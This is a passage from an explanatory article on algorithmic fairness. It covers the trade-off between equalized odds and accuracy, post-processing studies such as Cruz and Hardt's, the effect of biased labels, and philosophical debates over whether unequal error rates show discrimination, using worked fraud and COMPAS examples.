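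This measure of fairness is the gap in overall group loss, not in FPR or FNR, so a classifier that satisfies equalized odds can still be wrong more often about one group than the other. A classifier can also violate equalized odds when the overall error rates are equal. For example, the agency could be wrong about 20% of each group by wrongly flagging 40% of the honest people in A and missing every fraudster in B. Liang and colleagues show that their framework can also handle error rates if the loss depends on the group. For example, a group's error becomes its FPR if the loss counts only false positives and is divided by the group's share of honest people.

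The shape of the fairness-accuracy frontier depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced or group-skewed. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best algorithm. They are group-skewed if one group has the lower error even under the other group's best algorithm.

Here is an invented group-balanced case, in which the algorithm can't use group membership:

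| Algorithm | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best for A) | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 2 | 13% | 22% | 9 points |
| 3 (fairest) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| 4 | 22% | 13% | 9 points |
| 5 (best for B) | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

Moving along this frontier always helps one group and hurts the other. Suppose someone proposes an algorithm with errors of 14% and 24% because its gap of 10 points is half that of algorithm 1. Algorithm 2 is better for both groups and has a smaller gap. A similar improvement exists for any proposal that is worse for both groups than some available algorithm. If both its errors are at least 17%, algorithm 3 beats it. If one error is below 17%, the frontier contains an algorithm (or a random mixture of two) with the same error for that group and a lower error for the other, and so a smaller gap.

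Liang and colleagues illustrate the group-skewed case with two groups, Red and Blue. Half of each group has a positive outcome. The only input is a test that is always right for Red but right only 60% of the time for Blue.

| Rule | Error in Red | Error in Blue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
| Follow the test for a random half and toss a coin for the rest | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
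| Toss a coin for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

All three rules are on the frontier. The test has the same meaning in both groups, so the designer can't make it less useful for Red without also making it less useful for Blue. The only way to narrow the gap is therefore to raise both groups' errors. Liang and colleagues proved that points reached this way can lie on the frontier only if the inputs are group-skewed. Whether anyone should choose them is a moral question outside the theorem's scope.

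The frontier is simpler if the algorithm can use group membership without restriction. Each group can then have its own best rule, so both can reach their lowest error rates at once. With the fraud score, those rates are 25% in A and 13% in B. A's rate can't fall further, so the agency can narrow the gap only by making more mistakes about B. The frontier runs from error rates of 25% in A and 13% in B to 25% in both, and overall accuracy falls from 81% to 75%.

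Inputs tend to be group-balanced when their relationship to the outcome differs between groups, and group-skewed when they predict the outcome better for one group. If hospital records predict illness through a different formula for each group, with equally large random errors, the inputs are group-balanced. If the same formula holds for everyone but random errors are larger for one group, perhaps because hospitals keep poorer records of low-income patients, the inputs are group-skewed. Of the two healthcare datasets that Liang and colleagues examined, one was group-skewed and the other was a borderline case of balance, in which the two groups had equal errors at each group's best point.

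### Banning an input

A regulator often controls which inputs an algorithm may use but not how the algorithm uses them. Liang and colleagues model a regulator who cares about fairness and accuracy and a company or hospital that cares only about accuracy. The regulator can ban an input, add noise to it, or report it in broad categories. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the law school's admissions committee applicants' test scores as ranges instead of exact numbers.

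Their main result is that a complete ban on using group identity is worse for every regulator exactly when the remaining inputs are strictly group-balanced, provided that each group's best point gives the company a better result than having no information. Inputs are strictly group-balanced when each group has a strictly lower error than the other at its own best point. In the balanced example above, an algorithm with access to group identity could apply algorithm 1 to A and algorithm 5 to B. Both errors would be 10%, which is better than anything in the table on every count.

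With group-skewed inputs, a ban on using group identity hurts some regulators but not others. In the Red and Blue example, a regulator who wants the lowest errors gets 0% for Red and 40% for Blue with or without group identity. A regulator who cares most about equality does worse under the ban, which leaves both groups with an error of 50%. With group identity, this regulator could add noise to the test for Red until it was right only 60% of the time, giving both groups an error of 40%.

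Liang and colleagues also found that if group identity is available, completely banning any other input that would affect decisions makes every regulator worse off. If group identity isn't available, such a ban can be the best choice. In the Red and Blue example, a regulator who puts equality first should ban the test, because a company that saw the results would follow them and create a gap.

These results compare a complete ban on an input with the best possible control over it. They don't imply that regulators should give companies access to group identity, since a company that cares only about accuracy might use the full information in a way that widens the gap between groups. A regulator who can only allow or forbid an input therefore has a harder choice than the one in the theorem.

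### Why the last reductions cost the most

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, measured both sides of the trade-off in terms of information. Accuracy becomes the amount of information that a prediction provides about the outcome. Unfairness becomes the conditional mutual information between the prediction and the group, given the outcome:

I(Ŷ; G | Y).

The information a prediction gives about a person's group, beyond what the outcome reveals, is zero exactly when the classifier satisfies equalized odds. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. In the fraud example, a flag provides about 0.25 bits about fraud, out of a possible 0.93, and about 0.03 bits about the person's group beyond what the outcome reveals. This measure combines the gaps in false positive and false negative rates into one number, and the same definition works for any number of outcomes or groups.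 But it averages over everyone, so a large gap that affects a small group may barely increase it.

Randomizing between classifiers also fills any dents in this frontier. If the agency records which classifier it used for each person, a mixture's unfairness and its information about fraud are each weighted averages of the classifiers' values. Xu proved that the frontier is then concave, meaning it bends downward like an arch.

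If the frontier has no inward dents, each further reduction in unfairness lowers accuracy by at least as much as an equal reduction before it. In the equal-opportunity example, the loss likewise rises, from 0.01 to 0.08 points of accuracy for each point the gap narrows.

On a dataset of about 45,000 bank records, Xu found that unfairness could be reduced greatly with little loss of information about the outcome, but that the loss rose steeply as unfairness approached zero. A developer who allowed a very small violation could recover nearly all of the loss. This supports allowing a small violation rather than requiring exact equality, at least on data like these.

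### When a trade-off is unavoidable

A trade-off isn't inevitable, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds. Xu identified conditions under which it is:

- Among people with the same outcome, the other features carry no information about the group.
- Both groups include people with every outcome (a stricter version applies to continuous outcomes).
- Group membership helps predict the outcome even when the other features are known.

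Under the first two conditions, the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds is exactly as accurate as the best predictor that ignores the group. Under the third, any more accurate predictor must use the group and violate equalized odds.

For example, suppose the agency's only evidence is a document check that raises an alarm for 60% of fraudsters and 30% of honest people in both groups. An alarm doubles the odds of fraud, which raises the probability from 50% to 67% in A, but only from 20% to 33% in B. The most accurate policy is therefore to flag everyone who triggers an alarm in A and nobody in B. Its accuracy is 72.5%, but its TPRs are 60% in A and 0% in B. Flagging everyone who triggers an alarm in both groups satisfies equalized odds with an accuracy of 66.5%, the highest possible under that constraint. The check works equally well in both groups, so the whole trade-off comes from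 the difference in base rates.

The first condition rarely holds exactly in real data, as Xu acknowledges. Income, address and work history usually reveal something about a person's group even among people with the same outcome. On the Adult data, though, models outperformed a model without the protected attribute only when they violated equalized odds, as predicted.

Xu also suggests a quick way to estimate how much information about the outcome would be lost under stricter fairness. A developer trains one model with the protected attribute and one without it, then divides the difference in information about the outcome by the difference in unfairness. Because the frontier is concave, reducing unfairness below the second model's level should lose at least this much information per unit. The bound assumes that both models lie on the frontier, which trained models only approximate.

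### Estimating the frontier from a sample

All these limits describe a whole population, but an agency has only a sample. Liu and Molinari estimate Liang and colleagues' frontier by finding the lowest weighted sum of the two groups' errors for many pairs of weights. In the balanced example, the lowest unweighted sum is 34%, at algorithm 3, so no achievable pair of errors lies below the line on which the two errors add to 34%. Other weights, some negative, give other lines, and together the lines enclose the set of achievable pairs. Mathematicians call the function that describes these lines a support function.

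Liu and Molinari proved that the estimated outline approaches the true one as the sample grows, and they worked out how much the estimate varies by chance. They can therefore test whether an algorithm lies on the frontier, whether excluding an input is optimal, and how far an algorithm is from the fairest point. The first test could matter in court, because when an employer defends a hiring practice as a business necessity under American disparate-impact law, the challenger can reply that another practice would meet the same need with less disparity. Their 2024 method requires inputs that vary smoothly, so they propose adding a little random noise to inputs that take only a few values.

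Testing whether an existing algorithm can be improved doesn't require knowing the whole frontier. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) compares the algorithm with a candidate and tests whether the candidate is more accurate for both groups and fairer. The paper applies the test to an algorithm that selects patients for a care management program. The paper measures patients' needs by their number of active chronic illnesses.

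### How limited data affects each group

Fallah and colleagues studied what happens when a developer aims for a particular point on the frontier but must estimate the model from limited data. They assumed two groups, a single linear model for both, and squared prediction errors. Like Liang and colleagues, they measured fairness by the gap between the groups' overall errors. The developer chooses a weight for each group and minimizes the weighted average of the two groups' errors.

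They found that a small loss in the weighted average can hide large changes for each group. Suppose the model has one coefficient, b. Group A's error is (b − 1)², group B's is (b + 1)², and the weights are equal. The best choice is b = 0, where both errors equal 1. If the developer's estimate is off by 0.1, the results are:

| Coefficient | Error in A | Error in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
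| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The average rises by only 1%, but B's error rises by 21% and A's falls by 19%. Near the minimum of the average, the two groups' changes almost cancel out. Fallah and colleagues proved that, in a simple version of their model with large samples, each group has close to a 50% chance of doing better than the developer intended. The groups can't both do better, because the intended model already has the lowest possible weighted error.

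They also worked out how to divide a fixed number of observations between the groups. If the developer already knows how the features vary within each group, the best ratio is approximately

n_A / n_B = (w_A × σ_A × √v_A) / (w_B × σ_B × √v_B),

where w is the group's weight, σ is the typical size of the random variation in its outcomes, and v measures how widely its features vary. With equal weights and similar features, a group whose outcomes are twice as noisy should supply twice as many observations. A lender might be in this position if it has application forms from everyone but repayment records from only a few borrowers.

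If the developer must also learn how the features vary, there is a second source of error, which grows with the difference between the groups' ideal models and is smallest when the samples are equal in size. The more these models differ, the closer the developer should come to sampling the groups equally, even if one group has more weight. Even with equal samples, the same mistake in a shared model can do more harm to a group whose features vary more.

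In large samples, quadrupling both groups' data roughly halves Fallah and colleagues' bound on the error along the whole frontier. Following their sampling advice minimizes bounds on the loss, not the exact loss for any one dataset. The advice also doesn't directly concern gaps in false positive and false negative rates. The main pattern also appears in their extension to logistic regression, which is closer to the models that lenders and courts use.

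### What moves the frontier outward

Better features can improve the frontier itself. Suppose the fraud agency obtains a new record that helps with the 100 people in A who score between 50 and 60. It divides them into 50 people of whom 45 are fraudsters and 50 of whom 5 are. The agency can now flag the first 50 and leave the others alone:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error in A | 25% | 21% |
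| Lowest error in B | 13% | 13% |
| Highest accuracy without a fairness constraint | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Highest accuracy with equal group errors | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| Highest accuracy with equalized odds | 76.5% | 78.8% |

The new record can't make any point on the frontier worse, because the agency could always ignore it, and it can allow greater accuracy at a given TPR gap. But an agency that cared only about accuracy would now catch 79% of the fraudsters in A and still only 55% in B, so the TPR gap would widen from 15 to 24 points.

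The effect of new information also depends on which group it is about. If the record had instead reduced B's lowest error from 13% to 10%, equal group errors would still require an error of at least 25% in both groups, because the agency could not get A's error below that.

Collecting the same information about more people doesn't change the true frontier, but it helps a developer get closer to it. If a model predicts badly for a group because the training data includes too few of its members, adding more of them may be enough. If members of the group have identical records but different outcomes, the developer needs to record something new about them.

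## How much accuracy does equalizing error rates cost in practice?

Reported costs range from almost nothing to many percentage points of accuracy, partly because researchers equalize different things and start from different models. The fraud example gives four answers for the same 2,000 people. This table shows the loss compared with the most accurate classifier the agency could otherwise use:

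| | Flags only | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Equalized odds | 7.4 points | 4.5 points |

Equalized odds loses more accuracy than equal opportunity here, as in Hardt and colleagues' credit study, and using the score reduces both losses. The loss tends to be larger when base rates differ widely or there are more groups to match.

### Cruz and Hardt's 11,000 models

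Cruz and Hardt asked which method keeps the most accuracy for a given gap in error rates. They used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey: income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, moving house and employment. The datasets had 600,000 to 2.3 million records each.

They trained four ordinary types of model (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression), alone and with five fairness methods:

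| Fairness method | What it does | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trains normally | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | Re-encodes the data to hide group membership | 4 |
| Correlation remover | Removes correlations between features and group | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | Trains a random mixture of classifiers by the reductions approach | 4 |
| Grid search | Uses the reductions approach to find a single classifier | 3 |
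| FairGBM | Adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting | 1 |

Each test used 1,000 models, with 50 random choices of settings for each of the 20 pairings. They ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with only Black and white people. An eleventh test used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a survey of Americans' use of health care.

For each test, they followed the same procedure:

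1. Train all 1,000 models.
2. Unprocess each model on validation data, to find its highest accuracy without a fairness constraint.
3. Select the most accurate model, ignoring fairness.
4. Post-process that one model to a series of smaller gaps, one percentage point apart.
5. Compare the results with the 1,000 original models on test data.

In all 11 tests, the single post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every gap. "Matched" means that any difference was within the 95% confidence interval, so another model might have had a small advantage that the test could not detect. This is most likely on MEPS, which had only 49,075 records and the widest intervals.

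Unprocessing mattered because, on three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate underlying model came from a fairness method. Extra computation may explain some of these results, since exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. On the income task, once models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM were unprocessed, they had about the same accuracy and error-rate gaps as ordinary models. This suggests that the fairness training mainly shifted the groups' thresholds and did little to change how the models ranked people.

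The error-rate gap depended heavily on the number of groups. The most accurate income model had a gap of 38 points with four groups but 16 with two. With two groups and before any correction, the most accurate model had a gap below 10 points on four of the five tasks, and below 1 point on two. A study that compares only two groups may therefore find a small loss of accuracy because there was little gap to correct.

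Cruz and Hardt rank the methods, but their result doesn't show that the best one loses little accuracy. They tested only methods with usable public software, and only on tabular data, leaving images and text for later work.

### Later evidence on post-processing

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that building fairness into training typically achieves the best trade-off because it optimizes accuracy and fairness together. Țifrea and colleagues also wrote that post-processing usually does worse, but their own post-processing method, *FRAPPÉ*, matched training-based methods on several tabular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS.

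Two studies from 2026 are closer to Cruz and Hardt's view. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on artificial records, generated with added noise to protect real people's privacy. Post-processing reduced group differences the most and offered the best trade-offs. The standard equalized odds method was stable across privacy levels, while Pleiss and colleagues' calibrated version was the least predictable.

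*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* tested whether it helps to combine reducing the equalized odds gap during training with post-processing. On the census income data, it trained a model until the gap fell below 20 points, or 15 in a second version, and then post-processed the model. The combination usually performed better than one method alone and worse than the other.

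There is less evidence on images and text. El Kacemi and colleagues' intervals for their legal language model were too wide to show whether a training penalty had changed its error-rate gaps. Restrepo and colleagues compared models on retinal photographs rather than ways of correcting them, but their results show that a model can have a small gap between groups and still be useless. For glaucoma, general image-text models without extra training had an average AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, and a fairness score of 0.92 across age and sex groups. General image models with a small trained classifier on top had an AUC of 0.74 but a lower fairness score, 0.87.

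### When a correction meets new people

Thresholds that equalize error rates for one set of people may not do so for another. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, from September 2026, chose thresholds on training data with Fairlearn and then measured the gaps on separate test records. The table gives the equalized odds difference before and after correction, in percentage points:

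| Data and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, race | 54.3 → 6.1 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
| Health care use (MEPS), race | 3.4 → 3.0 | 5.3 → 7.1 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
| Census income, race | 72.8 → 31.4 | 73.2 → 83.6 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| COMPAS, race | 70.1 → 65.4 | 68.6 → 73.1 | 100 → 65.9 |
| Farm loans, business type | 0.5 → 4.7 | Not tested | 7.3 → 17.7 |

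The correction worked very well for two of the law school models but widened the gap for three of the four random forests. Random forests can almost memorize their training records. The health care forest classified about 99.6% of them correctly, so its scores on those records were a poor guide to its errors on new people. Choosing thresholds on held-out records solved a similar problem with demographic parity, reducing the random forest's gap after correction from 25.3 points to 3.7. Cruz and Hardt also chose their thresholds on data they had not used for training.

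Very small groups distorted some of the other figures. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A gap of 100 points means that one group has an error rate of 0% and another has 100%, which can easily happen when a group has only one member. Without these two groups, the gap for gradient boosting before correction was 29.6 points.

The study also reports accuracy losses of up to 15.9 points under demographic parity, but these probably overstate the effect of the fairness constraint. The original models used the default threshold, whereas the corrected ones used thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true-negative rate. If 20% of borrowers default, balanced accuracy gives a missed default four times the weight of a false alarm. The best threshold then falls from a 50% probability of default to 20%, even with no fairness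 constraint. On one set of consumer loans, gradient boosting predicted default for under 4% of borrowers before the correction and about 40% after it. The study did not measure the effect of changing the goal separately from the effect of the fairness constraint.

### Programs with limited places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no cost in four settings where an organization can help only a limited number of people:

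| Setting | Number selected | Groups compared | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to prevent jailing, Kansas | 500 people | White and non-white people | 12% |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | 500 properties | Higher- and lower-income areas | 43% |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students who are old for their grade and others | 25% |
| Help for school fundraising projects | 1,000 projects | High-poverty schools and others | 24% |

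The first three were projects with government agencies. The fourth was a hypothetical program that used public data from the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision among the selected cases and fairness as equality of recall, another name for the TPR, across groups. They therefore aimed for equal opportunity rather than equalized odds. They kept the total number selected fixed and chose how many to select from each group to equalize recall. They chose these numbers using data from one period and tested them on a later period, as a real program would have to.

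Before the adjustment, recall differed greatly between groups in all four settings. In the mental health program, it was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. After the adjustment, recall was nearly equal for the two groups, even in later periods. Results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each period's data, varied more. Average precision changed by at most 1 percentage point in any setting, and no change was statistically significant.

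With only five to ten test periods per setting, the lack of statistical significance doesn't prove there was no loss of accuracy. But the estimates are small. One percentage point of precision is five people out of 500 in the mental health program, or 100 students out of 10,000 in El Salvador.

The fraud example shows where such a cost comes from. Suppose the agency can inspect 600 people. It catches the most fraud by inspecting everyone who scores at least 60 in A and at least 80 in B. To equalize recall, it must give up about 38 inspections in A and make 38 more in B:

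| | Most fraud caught | Equal recall |
|---|---|---|
| People inspected in A and B | 450, 150 | 412, 188 |
| Recall in A and B | 70%, 55% | 64%, 64% |
| FPR in A and B | 20%, 5% | 18%, 7% |
| Precision | 76.7% | 74.8% |

Each person dropped from A had a 77.8% chance of having committed fraud, while each person added from B had a 47.6% chance. Each swap therefore lowered the expected number of fraudsters selected by the difference, about 0.3. If the people just below B's threshold had been almost as likely to have committed fraud as those dropped from A, the swaps would have lowered that number very little.

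Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this is often true when places are scarce, because many people on both sides of a high threshold need help. They expect a larger loss of accuracy where a program selects more people, or where the data predict need much better for one group. They haven't established this explanation, and precision in the mental health program stayed about the same for every number of places they tried. Their results are good evidence that programs like these can achieve equal opportunity with little loss of accuracy. They are much weaker evidence about equalized odds, which would also require closing the FPR gap that remains in the fraud example.

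### Accuracy measured against biased outcomes

A fairness constraint can appear to reduce accuracy when it really improves it, if the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose investigators miss a random half of the fraud in B. People in B who score 80 or above then appear to have a 37% chance of fraud instead of 73%. The classifier that best fits the records would therefore flag nobody in B. Compare it with one that catches 70% of fraudsters in each group, using thresholds of 60 in A and 50 in B:

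| | Nobody flagged in B | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the records | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| True accuracy | 77.5% | 80.5% |

The agency would measure a 4-point drop in accuracy when accuracy had actually risen by 3 points. With accurate records, the same constraint would reduce accuracy by 0.5 points compared with the most accurate classifier. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) concludes that a trade-off measured against biased outcomes is between fairness and past unfairness.

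Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), used simulation to test how biased outcome data affect the measured accuracy of fairer models. They used synthetic data and COMPAS data, treating the outcomes recorded in COMPAS as true. They added bias to the outcomes and trained models on the biased data. Fairer models often looked less accurate when tested against the biased outcomes, but were more accurate against the true ones.

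The result depends on the assumption that the true outcome is unrelated to group membership, so base rates are equal. Wick and colleagues measured fairness by selection rates, which are reasonable to equalize under that assumption. When they used COMPAS data with unequal base rates, fairness at first made the models less accurate, even against the true outcomes. It improved accuracy only when the added bias was strong enough.

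In comments published on the NeurIPS website, a peer reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) objected to its reliance on synthetic data. *ABCFair* (2024) partly addresses this objection by using a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels became more accurate on the unbiased ones as they became fairer. The methods that looked best in the usual comparison did worse on the unbiased labels. Cruz and Hardt's ranking also relies on recorded outcomes, but these are survey answers about matters such as commuting or employment, which seem less open to this kind of bias than arrests or hiring decisions.

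The type of bias affects which remedy works. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisited Wick and colleagues' experiments and found that reweighing, which gives each record a weight based on its group and label, corrected for a biased selection of records but not for biased labels.

With half of B's fraud missing from the records, even a perfect classifier appears to have an FPR of 11% in B, compared with zero in A. An agency that enforced equalized odds on these records would therefore reject it, while one that enforced equal opportunity would allow it. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, training with equal opportunity on data with this kind of bias finds the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels, whereas training with equalized odds does not.

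Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) make a different argument in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They assume that the outcomes are correct but the features are less informative for one group. In their example, exam scores are used to identify qualified people, who make up half of each group. Qualified people average 4 points in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. The standard deviation is 1 in all four cases.

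The most accurate cutoffs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which miss 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified people. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 equalizes these rates but raises the disadvantaged group's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%. If unqualified people averaged 0 in both groups, a cutoff of 2 would be both fair and as accurate as possible, with an error of 2.3% in each.

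Dutta and colleagues proved that, in their model, such an ideal distribution always exists for equal opportunity. This doesn't show that the ideal distribution describes the real world. They acknowledge that several distributions may fit and that the data alone can't identify the right one. In this example, the ideal also requires unqualified people in the disadvantaged group to score lower, which isn't an obvious way to correct for past disadvantage. Their more practical result is that new features make a group's outcomes easier to predict if and only if they add information that the existing features lack.

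## Does a difference in error rates show discrimination?

Closing an error-rate gap can reduce accuracy, so an organization needs a reason to do it. Discrimination would be a strong reason, but the word has several meanings. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes two from economics. In statistical discrimination, a decision-maker uses group membership to pursue an unprejudiced goal, as when a car insurer charges men more because they have more accidents. In taste-based discrimination, a decision-maker achieves less of the goal by treating a group worse, out of prejudice or ignorance of its members' abilities. For example, an employer might lose money by rejecting exceptionally qualified minority applicants.

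### The case for equal risk

An honest member of A has a 30% chance of a needless inspection, and an honest member of B has a 10% chance. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If committing fraud justifies an inspection, this principle amounts to equalized odds, and the difference between A and B is unfair. If strong evidence of fraud justifies it, the principle instead requires equal treatment of people with equally strong evidence against them. Much of the dispute is about whether to compare people who are equal in what they did or in the evidence against them.

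Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives agencies an incentive to collect better data. When an agency has poor information about a group, the group's honest members usually face needless inspections. Equalized odds shifts some of this burden to the agency, which can reduce it by improving its data.

In the fraud example, A is the group that limits the error rates both groups can share, so the agency gains most by spending its money on information about A. But if no better information about A exists, the agency can't act on that incentive, and equalizing the error rates means wrongly flagging more honest members of B.

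*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends a related measure. Hellman argues that precision is evidence about what to believe of a person with a given label, while fairness usually concerns what to do, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In one example, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but an untreated case would be fatal. Criminal courts treat false positives as the worse mistake, and accept that many guilty people will go free so that few innocent people are convicted.

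Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the FPR to the FNR in each group, and calls it "error ratio parity" when these ratios are equal. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The score thus appears to give less weight to false positives when the defendant is Black. Hellman compares this to a jury that convicts white defendants only if it has no reasonable doubt, but convicts Black defendants if they are more likely guilty than not.

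Error ratio parity is weaker than equalized odds. If one group has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, and another has rates of 20% and 40%, the ratios match even though both rates are twice as high in the second group. Hellman concedes that unequal ratios don't prove that anyone weighed the mistakes differently, because such ratios can arise even when everyone faces the same standard.

### One threshold, different error rates

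Suppose the agency knows each person's true probability of fraud, given everything in its records, and inspects everyone whose probability is at least 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, there are only two levels of risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% probability of fraud | 800 | 200 |
| People with a 10% probability of fraud | 200 | 800 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Honest people flagged | 320 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
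| FPR | 64% | 10% |
| Fraudsters missed | 20 of 500 | 80 of 200 |
| FNR | 4% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

The agency treats people at the same level of risk identically, but an honest member of A is more than six times as likely to be inspected as an honest member of B. Hellman's ratio is 16 in A and 0.25 in B. These differences come entirely from how many people in each group are at each level of risk.

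Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. To find out whether a decision-maker holds two groups to different standards, one should compare people at the margin, those who only just qualify for a decision. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates therefore reveal more about the distribution of risk than about the quality of the decisions.

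Equalizing the error rates in this example would require unequal standards. To bring A's FPR down to 10%, the agency would have to skip 675 of the 800 higher-risk people in A, while still inspecting all 200 people in B who are just as likely to have committed fraud.

A group's FPR can also fall without anyone being treated better. Suppose the agency starts screening another 500 people in A, each with a 10% probability of fraud. It flags none of them, but they add 450 honest people to the denominator, so A's FPR falls from 64% to 34%. The same 320 honest people still face an inspection. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar case in which prosecutors start charging more Black people with minor drug offenses. If courts release these new defendants before trial, the FPR for Black defendants falls, although the policy has arguably made Black people worse off.

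They also used the COMPAS data to show how equal FPRs can harm both groups. If preventing a violent crime is worth detaining four people, the best threshold is a 25% risk of violent crime. On their estimates, equalizing FPRs would move the threshold to about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures in reverse, which contradicts its conclusion.) Courts would then detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk is above it. Since people often commit violent crimes against someone they know, Black communities would bear much of the added danger.

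The case for a single threshold assumes that detention does equal harm to each group and that the risk estimates are accurate for everyone. Detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their families than to others, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such a difference could justify a higher threshold for Black defendants. COMPAS scores also overstate women's risk relative to men's. Women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, about as often as men with a score of 5, so a common cutoff would lead courts to detain some women while releasing riskier men.

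Even calibrated probabilities can hide discrimination. Suppose the agency ignored individual records in A and gave everyone there the group's average probability, 50%. The score would still be calibrated, but the agency would inspect all of A, including the 200 people whose records put their risk at 10%. A's FPR would rise from 64% to 100%. An unusually high error rate can therefore be a warning of discrimination, even though the rate of 64% was compatible with equal treatment. A bank could discriminate in the same way by judging applicants only by neighborhood, and so refusing creditworthy people in areas where many others default.

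Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the argument from incentives. In their COMPAS data, a model predicted violent rearrest about equally well for both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but the FPR was much higher for Black defendants. They made the predictions worse for Black defendants by replacing the scores of high-risk and low-risk people with averages. The FPRs became equal when the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. A developer required only to equalize FPRs could therefore meet the requirement by discarding information.

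That is a serious objection to using the FPR alone, but less so to equalized odds, which also requires equal true positive rates. At the same FPR, a nearly random score will generally flag a smaller share of the people who reoffend, so the developer would still fail that second requirement.

### Would anyone prefer to be in the other group?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a difference in FPRs isn't unfair in itself. In the main example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves either an A or a B, and 80% of the Bs that the teacher gives are correct in both sections:

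| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| FPR | 10% | 40% |

A student in Section 2 who deserved an A but got a B can complain about the mistake. But Long thinks the student has no reason to wish to have been in Section 1, where the same teacher would have used the same standards. Long argues that a difference in error rates isn't unfair to members of either group if it gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group.

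Long then supposes that the teacher grades Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, of which 3 are wrong. Section 1's FPR rises only to 15%, still well below Section 2's 40%, but a student should now prefer Section 2.

Whether the first conclusion is right depends on why the rates differ. If every paper that deserved an A had the same chance of getting a B, the two FPRs would be equal, apart from luck. So either the A papers in Section 2 look more like B papers, or the teacher expects less of that section and reads its papers less generously. In the first case, moving a paper to Section 1 wouldn't change its grade, and Long is right. The teacher's calibration doesn't rule out the second case, in which the move might change the grade and the student has a good complaint.

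Similarly, honest members of A may be flagged for fraud more often because their records resemble those of fraudsters. An honest person in B with the same record would also be flagged, so membership in A doesn't affect how the agency treats that record. But it may affect what is in the record. If people in A have irregular incomes because employers discriminate against them, for instance, an honest member of A could reasonably prefer to have been born into B. Long's argument would then defend the scoring rule against the charge of discrimination, but not the wider system.

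Long also points out that equal FPRs can work against a disadvantaged group. Suppose a program gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalize FPRs with COMPAS, the program would need a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white defendants. Some white defendants would get the money while Black defendants at equal risk would not. Equalizing FNRs instead would also favor white defendants, because Black reoffenders had the lower FNR.

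Long suggests that equal error rates seem fair because we confuse decisions under uncertainty with lotteries. Suppose 150 people are all known to be eligible for a trip, but 30 must stay behind. Everyone, man or woman, should have the same chance of missing out. But the fraud agency doesn't know who is honest, so it can't hold a lottery among honest people. It can equalize their risks only by changing the thresholds, which also changes the risks for fraudsters.

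Long still sees indirect reasons to care about the FPR. Detaining many harmless people from one community may do compounding damage, so each further mistake may harm the community more than the last. That extra harm would justify a higher threshold for detaining people from that community. A large FPR gap can also be a sign of miscalibration, or lead people to make damaging generalizations about the group.

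### A fair predictor that fails almost every test

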